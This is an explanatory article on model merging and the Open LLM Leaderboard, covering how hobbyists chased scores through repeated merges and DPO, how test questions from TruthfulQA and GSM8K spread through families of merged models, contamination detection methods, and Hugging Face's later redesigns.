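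For a company, a merged model that only matches the specialists it was made from can be enough. The company runs one model instead of several, and can improve one specialist without retraining the others. It knows which base model and data each parent came from, can train the parents to complement one another, and can test the merge on private questions. If merging makes the model worse at something, the company can train it further, as Upstage did after stacking layers.

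A smaller experiment suggests that, for merging, having clearly distinct specialities matters more than who owns the models. Hitit and colleagues took three mathematics and three medical fine-tunes of Qwen3 8B from the Hub. A merge of all six did about as well in each field as a merge of only that field's three models. The results for Qwen3 4B were similar with Task Arithmetic and TIES. Hobbyists could therefore combine public specialist models with little loss, provided the model cards were accurate about what each model was and where it came from.

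## The Open LLM Leaderboard as a contest

Hobbyists who reported that a merge or a DPO run had improved a model usually cited the model's score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran from 2023 until March 2025. Anyone could submit an open-weight model, and Hugging Face tested it for free. The company's RLHF team created the ranking for its own work after finding it nearly impossible to compare published models, according to *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, a June 2024 post by the leaderboard's maintainers. Developers gave scores without code to reproduce them, and most used the prompts and settings that best suited their own model.

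### Six tests and one average

The leaderboard had four tests at first and six by the winter of 2023–24. Hugging Face ran them with a fixed version of EleutherAI's Harness, an open-source testing program, so every model answered the same questions in the same order. The table shows the range of scores in the results Hugging Face later archived.

| Test | Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
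| ARC | School science questions | 19.7 | 87.5 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene | 20.7 | 92.8 |
| MMLU | Questions from 57 subjects | 17.8 | 89.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Telling true answers from common misconceptions | 27.9 | 82.3 |
| Winogrande | Choosing which of two words fits a gap | 47.2 | 91.5 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics problems | 0 | 88.2 |

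Five of the six tests are multiple choice. For these, the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the possible answers, so the model does not have to write anything. For the sixth, GSM8K, the model writes out a solution and the program extracts the final number. The leaderboard ranked models by the plain average of the six scores. The highest average in the archive is 81.3.

The leaderboard evaluated every model with the same program, but the scores still depended on choices in that program's code. In 2023, LLaMA led the ranking with an MMLU score well below the one in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between the programs that people used to run MMLU.

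Raising one of the six test scores alone by 12 points lifts a plain average by 2 points, the same as gaining 2 points on every test. Scores on GSM8K, a mathematics test, ranged over 88 points, compared with 44 for Winogrande, so someone looking for a large gain would do better with mathematics.

### What a high rank brought

More than 2 million people visited the leaderboard in the ten months before June 2024, and about 300,000 used it each month. Its maintainers, Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, listed "earning public recognition" among the reasons for submitting a model. A hobbyist had few other ways to get that many people to look at a 7-billion-parameter fine-tune.

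By June 2024, Hugging Face had tested more than 7,500 models and found that the community made little use of many of them, including some at the top of the leaderboard. People mostly used new base models from companies such as Meta and Alibaba, along with a few high-quality chat models.

A high rank also made a model a candidate for merging into new ones. Maxime Labonne, whose DPO tutorial many hobbyists had followed, built Automerger, a tool that merged two models picked at random from the leaderboard's top 20. No one had to judge whether the models were good at anything except the leaderboard's tests. The tool used SLERP with 40% probability and DARE–TIES with 60%, always with the same settings.

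### Merge, tune, submit, repeat

People who merged by hand followed much the same procedure. They merged two models from near the top of the leaderboard, tuned the result with DPO, submitted it and started again from the new ranking. *Kukedlc/NeuTrixOmniBe-DPO* (2024) is a typical example. In February, its maker merged two 7-billion-parameter models, one of which, judging by its name, had already been tuned with DPO, and then ran DPO on the Intel preference pairs from Labonne's tutorial. The model averaged 76.17 on the leaderboard.

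The model scored 89.03 on HellaSwag and 85.16 on Winogrande, both close to the highest scores in the archive. Matching the archive's best on both would have added only 1.7 points to the average, so further gains had to come mainly from the other four tests.

Merging and adapter training were already cheap, and Hugging Face tested the models at its own expense, on its research cluster's spare capacity. Some models that reached the top had gone through more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging.

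The parent models did not vary much. *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging* examined 110 of Automerger's merges and counted how often each model had served as the base. The five most common bases accounted for 47 of the 110. Three of those five have "Experiment24" or "Experiment26" in their names, so they were probably closely related. The analysis also found that merges with higher TruthfulQA scores tended to do worse on the other three test collections it used.

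### The best of many attempts

Repeated submission helps even if nobody learns anything from the results. A test includes only a sample of the possible questions, so a model's score differs from its true ability by chance. A model that would solve 70% of all problems like those in GSM8K will typically score about 1.3 points above or below 70 on its 1,319 test problems. Averaging six tests partly cancels these errors, leaving a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points.

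Suppose several equally good models each get a score with an independent, normally distributed error of this size. The table shows how far the highest score is likely to exceed their common ability.

| Attempts | Standard deviations above the mean | Leaderboard points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.3 |

Someone who reports only the best of 100 attempts, which is called best-of-N selection, therefore gains about a point from luck. The first ten attempts already bring more than half a point, while going from 100 attempts to 1,000 adds only 0.3 points.

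Submitting the same model 100 times would not work, because the same weights and questions give the same score. The attempts have to differ, and merges of the same few parents do not differ much. Their weights are nearly the same, so they get mostly the same questions right and wrong. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of any two attempts, $\sigma$ their standard deviation and $m_N$ the figure from the middle column of the table, the expected lead of the best attempt is

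$$m_N\,\sigma\,\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the errors in the merges' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the best of 100 merges scores only 0.8 standard deviations above the group's mean, or about 0.3 points. The shared part of the error raises or lowers every score together, so picking the highest score gains nothing from it.

Over several rounds, however, repeated selection slowly fits a model to the leaderboard's questions, even if no one trains on them. Each person starts from the previous winner, whose score includes some luck, and is scored on the same questions. A merge that stays close to that winner keeps many of its lucky answers and may add a few more by chance.

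Real attempts differ in quality, so picking the highest score also tends to pick better models. The score alone does not show how much of the lead comes from ability, but testing the models on new questions of the same kind would, because the part due to luck would disappear.

Small leads are especially doubtful. The DARE merge that ranked first among 7-billion-parameter models in January 2024 was 0.2 points ahead of one of its parents. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, their scores would typically differ by about that much by chance alone.

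### The leaders of winter 2023–24

That winter, fine-tunes with around 70 billion parameters held the top of the overall ranking, and merges of Mistral 7B fine-tunes filled the places below them, ahead of many larger models. Upstage, which made the layer-stacked model SOLAR in the same period, chose among its merges by their average score on the leaderboard's six tests.

The merges seemed worse in use than their scores suggested. On the leaderboard's forum, the hobbyist Phil337 pointed to hundreds of Mistral 7B merges ranked above Mixtral, Mistral AI's much larger model, and above a 34-billion-parameter fine-tune of the Chinese model Yi. Phil337 considered both clearly better than any 7-billion-parameter model. Einstein v4, an ordinary fine-tune of Mistral 7B that scored 66.7, seemed to Phil337 about as good as merges that scored 76. These are one tester's impressions, but the maintainers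 had reached a similar view and were already hiding merges from the default display.

The discussion had begun when gate369 complained about that decision in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*. The display put merges in the same hidden group as deleted models and models flagged for problems, which gate369 objected cast suspicion on honest work. Most visitors had not seen that gate369 had reached first place several times.

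A maintainer replied that the main problem was tracing a model's lineage. With an ordinary fine-tune, people can usually find out what the base model is and what data was used for fine-tuning. By then the leaderboard contained merges of merges of models that their makers had deleted, so nobody could reconstruct what data had gone into them. Test questions could be in that data without the person merging the models knowing. After a few rounds of merging, fine-tuning and DPO, the maintainer wrote, models often had "academic results that do not translate well to actual use".

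The filter worked only if people labelled their merges. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, a discussion from late 2024, the user fblgit complained that some submitters had marked merges as ordinary models. The maintainers promised to flag reported cases and explained that they had asked for labels because merging takes far less computation than training. Fewer people saw models labelled as merges, which gave submitters a reason to omit the label.

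Wrong documentation was a problem among the largest models too. *Questionable results for the current top models* describes how ammarali32 downloaded the two highest-ranked models in early 2024, both adapters, and merged them into what was supposed to be their base. ammarali32 measured 62 on TruthfulQA, while the leaderboard showed 79, and eventually found that the model card for MoMo-72B-LoRA-V1.4 named the wrong base model. The leaderboard score may have been right, but nobody could have reproduced it from the public description.

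Few people were available to check models for contamination. In early 2024, TNTOutburst opened a discussion titled *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?* A maintainer replied that the team was "stretched quite thin" and had put work on contamination on hold while it finished a new testing program.

### The June 2024 redesign

In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six tests. It explained that the old ones had become too easy, and that models were reaching human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some newer models also seemed to have been trained on test questions or very similar material, especially from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, which some instruction datasets contained. MMLU also included wrong answers, and the GSM8K setup cut off a model's output at the first colon, so some wordy models lost nearly all their points.

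| New test | Task |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Harder knowledge questions with ten options instead of four |
| GPQA | Doctoral-level science questions, with access restricted to keep them out of training data |
| MuSR | Murder mysteries and similar puzzles about 1,000 words long |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from a set of high-school competitions |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions, such as including a certain keyword |
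| BBH | 23 varied tasks in reasoning, language and general knowledge |

The team also changed how the scores added up. On a question with two options, guessing earns 50%, so a raw score of 52 means almost nothing. The new leaderboard rescaled each multiple-choice score so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect result 100:

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\text{raw score} - \text{guessing score}}{100 - \text{guessing score}}$$

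Rescaling counts any score below the guessing level as 0. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. After rescaling, the two-option scores become 4 and 0, and B leads 5 to 2. B can solve some of the written problems, whereas neither model does much better than guessing on the two-option test.

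Rescaling still left an incentive to concentrate on one test. On GPQA, guessing among four options earns 25%, so a raw score 12 points above that becomes 16 after rescaling and adds 2.7 points to the six-test average. But gains were much harder to achieve on GPQA, since most models of the time scored close to guessing.

Other changes were meant to handle the large number of submissions. Hugging Face had tested models in the order they arrived, and some users submitted many variants at once. Under the new system, logged-in users voted on which models to test first, so someone who submitted 100 nearly identical merges could no longer count on having them all scored quickly. Hugging Face also created a "maintainer's choice" list, which gave priority to models from established companies, groups and individual users.

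Qwen2-72B-Instruct, from Alibaba, led the first new ranking with 43.02, ahead of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct with 36.67. Companies had made all of the top ten models, but that does not prove that the merges had been weak, because Hugging Face tested the models on the maintainers' list first. Stronger evidence is that some models that had done well on GSM8K scored almost nothing on the new mathematics test. Hugging Face also noticed that chat models sometimes did much worse at mathematics than their base models. It suspected that chat training had damaged this ability by making the models too wordy, but the scoring program turned out to be part of the cause.

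### Correct answers marked wrong

The mathematics test had 1,324 problems. Each prompt included five worked examples that gave the final answer in a fixed closing sentence, and the scoring program searched the model's response for that sentence. If a model solved the problem but put its answer in a box, as mathematicians often do in typeset solutions, the program marked it wrong. It also failed to read many intervals and matrices, and it did not accept 0.333333 for 1/3.

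Users noticed this in 2024. SandInTheDunes asked in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly* why the chat version of a Qwen model scored so much worse at mathematics than its base model. A maintainer replied that such chat models did not follow the format of the examples. Following a format is a useful skill, but the leaderboard already measured it with IFEval, and visitors read the mathematics score as a measure of mathematical ability.

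In February 2025, the leaderboard team rescored all 3,751 models submitted since June with a new answer checker, Math-Verify. According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), models gained credit for 61 more problems on average, or 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and scores for DeepSeek models almost tripled. In algebra, a few models gained nearly 90 points. Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead in mathematics, followed almost entirely by Qwen derivatives.

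The top four models in the overall ranking kept their places, but many others rose by 200 places or more. An average gain of 4.66 points on one of the six tests adds less than 0.8 points to the overall score, but the ranking was so crowded that small gains could move a model many places. Scores in Hugging Face's table of results run from 0.74 to 52.1. Even if 3,751 models had been spread evenly over that range, there would have been about 73 per point, and a rise of 200 places would have taken less than 3 points.

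In the eight months before the correction, a competitor could make a large gain with a fine-tune or merge that only taught a model to write the expected closing sentence. The lineage problem also remained. The new table listed each model's base model and generation number, which went as high as 10.

### Retirement in March 2025

Hugging Face closed the leaderboard a month after the rescoring. By then it had tested more than 11,000 models, according to *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team. On 14 March burtenshaw, a member of staff, announced that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others, including Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, and rankings for models that handle images, for reward models and for agents. burtenshaw argued that sharing the work across the community was more sustainable than depending on one company to test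 every model.

Some hobbyists were angry. One, who claimed to have made the top Mistral 7B model, replied that the recommended rankings mostly listed large providers' models, and that individuals could no longer "measure or compete with other models". Smaller developers did lose something useful along with the contest, because Hugging Face had given a student's fine-tune the same free test as Meta's latest release.

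### Community Evals

In February 2026 Hugging Face introduced a different system. Hugging Face's *Community Evals* (2026) gave two reasons. First, top models had little room left to improve on the familiar tests, with scores above 91% on MMLU and 94% on GSM8K, yet some high-scoring models still failed at practical work. Second, papers, model cards and testing sites reported different scores for the same model.

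Under the new system, each approved test has its own leaderboard on the Hub. The short initial list included MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. The owner of a test publishes a file that specifies how to run it. Scores are stored in files in each model's repository, and the Hub collects them for the rankings. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and it appears with a "community" label while the proposal is open. A "verified" label means the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a standard program.

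This removes the official six-test average that people had tried to raise by repeatedly merging and submitting models, so a 12-point gain on one test only moves a model up that test's ranking. Hugging Face's evaluation team does publish a combined table, *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026*, which covers 11 tests and lets visitors sort by any of them. Hugging Face also no longer tests every submission itself, so a person with 100 merges has to find the computing power to score them.

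The default display matters even more to hobbyists. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* explains that rankings now show only base models unless the test's owner chooses otherwise. The company's March 2026 documentation did not mention this setting, so it was probably added later that year. This default excludes ordinary fine-tunes as well as the merges that the old leaderboard hid. A hobbyist's model can still show its scores on its own page, but a high score no longer puts it in front of everyone who views the ranking.

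Selective reporting has become easier in other ways. The original leaderboard gave every model the same test because developers had been choosing settings that flattered their own models, and many scores now come from developers again. A developer can remove a disputed community score by closing the proposal, and the owner of a test can hide a model whose results look doubtful. The public specification and the verified label make a score easier to check, but they don't show how many other versions the developer tried first, so a verified score can still be the best of 100 versions.

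Hugging Face acknowledged in its announcement that the system would not stop people from training on test questions. It presented the system as a way to show who had tested what, how and when.

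## How test questions spread through families of models

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. In the winter of 2023–24, it gave some hobbyist models an unearned advantage on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Much of the contamination came from public preference data. Two popular datasets contained prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the leaderboard's six tests. People who merged models trained on that data could spread the effect without knowing it.

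### TruthfulQA in UltraFeedback and Nectar

UltraFeedback, the GPT-4-labelled dataset behind Zephyr, took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. Cui and colleagues checked the dataset for contamination against only three other test sets, including AlpacaEval. They searched for shared runs of 13 words and removed 48 matching examples. They thought checking every test was impractical, and advised people to compare UltraFeedback with their own tests before using it.

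In autumn 2023, Nathan Lambert reported the TruthfulQA overlap to the leaderboard's maintainers in a post titled *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. He named Zephyr and a model his own institute was building, and warned that the data probably gave them an unrealistic boost. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models, then closed the discussion for inactivity.

The institute's model was Tülu 2. The paper on it, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), left TruthfulQA out of comparisons that included models trained on UltraFeedback, but the leaderboard still counted the test in every model's score.

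The problem came up again in December, in a discussion titled *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. The opening post added Nectar, a Berkeley preference dataset in which some entries are labeled as coming from TruthfulQA. Another participant listed ten models from the leaderboard's top 20 that seemed linked to one of the datasets. Two turned out to rely on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. The other eight were LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, which its maker had tuned on Nectar, and models that appeared to descend from it.

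SaylorTwift, one of the maintainers, tested models from the list with an unfinished tool and reported contamination with at least TruthfulQA. Hugging Face flagged those models and began hiding flagged entries by default. It could not easily test the whole leaderboard because it had not saved the detailed probabilities the tool needed. By then, people had merged the top models with one another, tuned the results and merged them again.

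### How a preference pair can raise a multiple-choice score

Each UltraFeedback pair consists of a question and two answers written by language models. The pairs do not contain TruthfulQA's answer options, so a model cannot learn from them which option is marked correct, but it can still gain points because of how the test is scored.

For each question $x$, the leaderboard's program measured the probability that the model gave to every listed answer $a$. The score was the share that went to true answers:

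$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\sum_{a\ \text{true}} \pi(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a\ \text{listed}} \pi(a \mid x)}$$

With one true and one false answer, this equals $\sigma\big(\log \pi(a_{\text{true}} \mid x) - \log \pi(a_{\text{false}} \mid x)\big)$. DPO's loss also depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers to the same prompt. If the prompt is a test question, the chosen answer is accurate and the rejected one repeats a misconception, DPO trains almost exactly what the test measures.

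Suppose a test question is whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Before training, the true option's log-probability minus the false option's is −0.2, so the model scores 0.45. In the earlier worked example, DPO widened the gap between two training answers by 5. If only a fifth of that change carries over to the test's wording, the difference rises to +0.8 and the score to 0.69. The score can rise even if likelihood displacement makes the true answer less likely, as long as the false answer's probability falls proportionally more.

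The effect of overlap with a test depends on which answers the preference data labels as better. Zephyr's chosen answers had the highest average score across four qualities, only one of which was truthfulness, so some pairs may have favoured a false answer. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a case where overlap may have done more harm than good. Its developers found prompts from RewardBench, a test of reward models, in their preference data, removed the affected pairs and retrained. They suspected that many of the removed pairs conflicted with the preferences that score well on the test.

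### What DPO does without the test questions

DPO can also raise TruthfulQA scores when the data contains none of its questions. One of the two models cleared in December was Upstage's SOLAR 10.7B-Instruct. Upstage had used a copy of UltraFeedback from which the Allen Institute had removed the TruthfulQA prompts. Kim and colleagues measured what DPO on this copy alone did to one of their supervised models:

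| Test | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 65.87 | 71.42 | +5.55 |
| HellaSwag | 85.55 | 88.49 | +2.94 |
| MMLU | 65.31 | 66.14 | +0.83 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.93 | 72.04 | +14.11 |
| Winogrande | 81.37 | 81.45 | +0.08 |
| GSM8K | 64.14 | 58.83 | −5.31 |
| Average | 70.03 | 73.06 | +3.03 |

TruthfulQA accounted for 2.4 of the 3.0 points gained on average. A large rise in TruthfulQA after DPO is therefore weak evidence of contamination.

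Other chat models show similar jumps. Kim and colleagues list the base Mistral 7B at 42.2 on TruthfulQA and Mistral AI's own chat version at 68.3. Mistral AI's training data is not public, so contamination could have contributed to that jump.

The hobbyist Phil337 suggested that models could score well on TruthfulQA by rejecting claims in general, because the test asks about popular misconceptions. In *Reasoning behind including TruthfulQA?*, Phil337 reported that high-scoring models also denied more true statements, such as that an actor had appeared in a film. A weakness in the multiple-choice format could also have inflated scores. TruthfulQA's creators addressed it in January 2025, in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, but models scored about the same on the corrected version, so few had probably exploited the weakness.

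These findings make the December evidence harder to interpret. LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO had reached first place after DPO on Nectar raised its TruthfulQA score from 63.95 to 68.83, a third of the gain SOLAR made with clean data. But SOLAR started from a model with only supervised training, while LeoScorpius came from models already tuned with DPO and had less to gain. Training the same model with and without the TruthfulQA prompts would have separated the effect of those prompts from the effect of DPO itself, but no one in these discussions reported doing so.

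### From Marcoroni to NeuralBeagle14

Marcoroni-7B-v3, a parent of LeoScorpius, also led to some of the best-known merges of that winter. The account AIDC-ai-business made Marcoroni by applying DPO to a merge called MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. In *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, users accused the makers of hiding their training data. The makers replied that they had used parts of three public datasets: the Intel pairs, Argilla's version of UltraFeedback, and Nectar.

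Argilla had more than one version of UltraFeedback. In *TruthfulQA contamination*, a question to another model's developers, YodelJudo mentions a version with "cleaned" in its name, but Marcoroni's developers linked to one without that label. They also said they had removed possible duplicates and used only part of the data, so the number of TruthfulQA questions in Marcoroni's training data is unknown.

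Phil337 argued that a model already heavily tuned with DPO could not gain five more points on TruthfulQA without contamination. Phil337 had also found that Marcoroni scored lower than its parent in a private test, 57 points to 61. Marcoroni's makers had replaced a faulty upload before that test, so the upload does not explain the lower score, but Phil337 acknowledged that the result was not evidence of contamination. A maintainer declined to flag the model without more proof. Marcoroni's makers then removed it from the Hub, and the maintainers marked its results as "deleted" and closed the case.

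The merges made from it remained. The user rishiraj described the consequences in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, and another participant traced the line as far as two popular models by Maxime Labonne:

| Model | Made from | Evidence of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, with DPO | Inferred from the datasets its makers named |
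| Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | A merge of several models | Inferred; the documented link to a flagged model was for version 0.2 |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | The two models above, merged | Inferred from its parents |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Marcoro14, tuned by Argilla | Inferred from its parent |
| Beagle14-7B | The Argilla model and UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1, merged | Inferred from the first parent; users only suspected the second |
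| NeuralBeagle14-7B | Beagle14, with DPO | Inferred from its parent |

The participant called Labonne's two models "definitely contaminated" but cited no test of any model in the table. The closest test result was for Marcoroni's parent, MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling, and covered GSM8K, not TruthfulQA.

The family tree of these models is well supported, but it doesn't show how much of the contamination's effect carried over to later models. Merging models by averaging weakens changes that only one parent has. Contamination could therefore fade when people merged an affected model with a clean one, and persist when they merged related models, as many did.

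Researchers used models from the same family in published work. Yu and colleagues, who introduced the DARE merging method, made two merges for the leaderboard. The first, supermario_v1, combined NeuralBeagle14 with Turdus, both of which descended from Beagle14. The second, supermario_v2, which reached first place, combined two other models, WildMarcoroni-Variant1-7B and WestSeverus-7B-DPO-v2.

MichaelKarpe reports in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models* that Turdus's author had acknowledged it was contaminated, but described it as less so than an earlier model. The author argued in its defence that Turdus also improved on the five tests other than Winogrande. Yu and colleagues' merge beat Beagle14 by 3.0 points on Winogrande, which added 0.5 to its average. Its overall lead was only 0.09, so without that gain it would have scored lower than Beagle14.

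MichaelKarpe found that every 7-billion-parameter model then ranked above NeuralBeagle14 appeared to be contaminated, mostly through Turdus or the related Garrulus. The case for contamination was much stronger here than for Marcoroni because of the developer's admission.

### Testing a model for questions it has seen

When the training data is available, researchers look for contamination mainly by searching the data for text that matches the test questions. When it isn't, they use membership tests, which check for signs that a model was trained on a particular text. Models usually predict text more accurately if they were trained on it, but some questions are easy to predict anyway, so the test needs a baseline.

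The leaderboard's users relied on a program by Weijia Shi, a co-author of the paper on which it was based. In outline, it works like this:

1. Generate up to 100 alternative versions of a test item.
2. Measure how well the suspect model predicts the real item and the alternatives, using a reference model as the baseline.
3. Record the fraction of alternatives that the suspect model predicts better than the real item.
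4. Report the share of test items for which that fraction is below 0.1.

If a model predicts a real item better than 97 of 100 alternatives, the item scores 0.03 and counts as suspicious. If 95% of the items count as suspicious, the program prints 0.95. According to the program's instructions, a printed value above 0.85 means contamination is highly likely.

A user ran the program on trinity-v1, one of the flagged models, with Mistral 7B as the reference, and posted a GSM8K result of 0.95 in the December discussion. This means that nearly all the test questions were unusually predictable for trinity-v1. It does not mean that 95% of the test was in the training data, or that contamination was 95% likely.

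Mistral 7B, the base model of the whole family, had nearly the same result. In *Tool*, a discussion of a public version of the program, Yeyito reported 0.91 for the base model, using the first LLaMA as the reference. Most fine-tunes of Mistral 7B were at about 0.95, though Zephyr was lower, at 0.7 to 0.8. The high figure for trinity-v1 could therefore come from Mistral AI's pretraining, later fine-tuning, or both.

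The reference model also affects the result. Yeyito started with LLaMA, the program's default, then switched to testing each fine-tune against its own base model, which is better for finding what the fine-tuning added. Kim and colleagues used SOLAR's own base model and got 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.70 on GSM8K. Before the switch, Yeyito had got 0.95 on GSM8K for meow, a hobbyist's fine-tune of SOLAR.

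A high GSM8K result can also have a legitimate cause. The test comes with separate training problems that anyone may use. MetaMath, a popular dataset, consists of rewritten versions of those problems and others from another mathematics set. MetaMath's developers said they had never used test questions, but their data is so similar in style to the test that it could still make the test questions more predictable to a model trained on it.

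Yeyito described other weaknesses in *Worries that I have with this implementation*. To save memory, the public version generated 50 alternatives instead of 100, which could change a result by 0.04, as much as the gap between Mistral 7B and its typical fine-tune. Yeyito had checked the program on models known to be clean or contaminated and found it accurate for four tests, which did not include GSM8K. Another user could not find the 0.85 threshold in the research paper and thought the program calculated something different from the paper's formula.

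Yeyito asked people not to use the results to accuse anyone of cheating, and soon stopped testing because it cost too much.

### Arguments over flagging

Most of the contamination looked accidental. One participant in the December discussion told a newcomer that people who train on contaminated data "usually aren't cheating", because a few test questions are easy to miss among hundreds of thousands of examples. But some developers knowingly used test material. When a user asked in *truthfulqa* why a small chat model's TruthfulQA score was so high, its maker admitted training it on parts of TruthfulQA and ARC.

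CultriX, who described themselves as an amateur, was probably more typical. They made their model MistralTrix by fine-tuning a public merge on the Intel pairs for about an hour. In a request to flag MistralTrix, the user kno10 pointed out that both parents of that merge were already flagged. An earlier complaint was about a dataset CultriX had not used. When CultriX asked for the evidence, kno10 traced the model back through four others to LeoScorpius and its training data, Nectar.

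One of those links was doubtful. The merge's model card listed quantum-v0.01 as a parent, but the evidence was about quantum-dpo-v0.1. The flags on the merge's two parents pointed to a discussion that no longer explained why they had been flagged. A maintainer suggested that someone had edited a comment or that the team had linked to the wrong page.

CultriX complained of being treated as guilty until proven innocent. The maintainer replied that the leaderboard had not flagged MistralTrix and was hiding it only because it was a merge. CultriX apologized for the remark and agreed that the model should be flagged if it was contaminated.

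Some people liked the flagged models. LeChuck76, who used models for conversation in fantasy games, ranked go-bruins-v2.1.1 above all others, including models with 20 billion parameters. Slayery valued its grasp of humour and emotion. A maintainer replied that contamination might not matter to them, since they did not need a chatbot to do mathematics. Phil337 agreed that the model was good and more balanced than earlier leaders, but found it far weaker than Mixtral on hard questions.

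Fblgit, whose own models were among those under suspicion, called the flagging a Salem witch hunt. Fblgit argued that if the leaderboard flagged Intel's neural-chat model over GSM8K, it would have to flag all of the top 50 models of that size. Fblgit also argued that seeing a few mathematics questions could not explain gains of two points on ARC, and that users could tell the models had improved. Fblgit wanted Hugging Face to replace GSM8K rather than flag models. A few months later, Hugging Face replaced all six tests.

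Labonne, who had the most popular models at stake, asked for them to be flagged. "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models", Labonne wrote, and started building new merges from cleaner parent models. Labonne also agreed with fblgit that GSM8K and TruthfulQA were bad tests, and thought the newer merges seemed better than the uncontaminated models.

Hugging Face had rejected automatic flagging because people could use it against competitors' models, so the maintainers had to check each report by hand. Users often had no better way to judge. When mishaml77 warned people about trinity-v1 on the model's own page, in *Warning DPO merges are contaminated with test data from benchmarks*, another user asked how anyone could tell which models were contaminated.

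Scores could also rise for reasons other than contamination. In a later discussion titled *FLAG*, users accused the Korean company Saltlux of contaminating its luxia-21.4b model with GSM8K questions after its score rose between versions. Saltlux answered that the leaderboard cut off GSM8K answers at the first colon, so it had rebuilt its training data to use fewer colons. The leaderboard did have this fault, so such a change could raise a model's score without training on test questions or improving its mathematical ability.

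### How much contamination raised scores

Phil337 estimated that go-bruins' leaderboard average, which was about 75, should have been about 66. Contamination with TruthfulQA cannot explain all of that gap, because the average covers six tests, so nine points on it equal 54 points on a single test. The model scored about 70 on TruthfulQA. If it had only matched Mistral 7B's score there, its average would have fallen by less than five points.

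Three tests account for most of its lead over the base model:

| Test | Mistral 7B | go-bruins, approximate | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.8 | 71 | +5.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.2 | 70 | +4.6 |
| ARC | 60.0 | 72 | +2.0 |

Clean DPO data can produce much of the TruthfulQA gain, as it did for SOLAR, and some of the GSM8K gain presumably came from legitimate training problems. The LeoScorpius run is a better guide to how much a single DPO run on contaminated data could add. It gained 4.9 points on TruthfulQA, which raised its average by 0.8, and some of that gain may have been genuine. An increase of 0.8 is a small improvement in measured ability, but it was enough to change the order at the top of the leaderboard.

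Testing models on new questions of the same kind measures score inflation more directly. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) used new human-written problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Many models, including some from the Mistral and Phi families, did worse on these than on GSM8K. This fits Yeyito's result for Mistral 7B and suggests that some of the inflation was there before any hobbyist tuned the model.

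Large companies' models had the same problem. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiled 566 reports on contamination from 23 contributors. It lists 24 affected test sets for GPT-3, 16 for GPT-4 and five for Mistral's model, though it counts any overlap above zero. The 16 for GPT-4 include all six tests on the original leaderboard. These counts partly reflect which companies published checks of their own data.

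Test questions also keep turning up in pretraining text. The *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* searches eight large text collections for them. It found 74.2% of GSM8K in one collection but no more than 7.3% in any of the others. Two collections contained 40% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. None contained any of LiveCodeBench, a programming test that regularly adds new problems.

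Finding a test question in a model's training data does not show how much it raised the model's score. *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs* (Mathis, 2025) compared accuracy on mathematics problems that had and had not appeared in pretraining data. Contamination raised accuracy modestly at certain levels of difficulty, and Mathis considered it unlikely to be the main reason for recent progress in mathematics. Those questions were scattered through huge pretraining datasets. Contamination in fine-tuning data could have a larger effect, because fine-tuning uses far fewer examples and often repeats them.

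### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Mathis also found that none of the detection methods tested reliably distinguished contaminated problems from clean ones, and that combining them hardly helped. This is probably because a question that appears once in pretraining leaves fewer traces in a model than one used in fine-tuning. The methods may therefore work better on hobbyist fine-tunes, but a clean result is weak evidence that the base model is uncontaminated.

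A method described in OpenCompass, an open-source testing toolkit, doesn't need a clean reference model. It compares how well a model predicts the GSM8K training problems, the test problems and a new set that GPT-4 wrote in the same style. If the model predicts the test problems much better than the new ones, it has probably seen them. The new set has to match the original closely, or the comparison mostly measures a difference in style.

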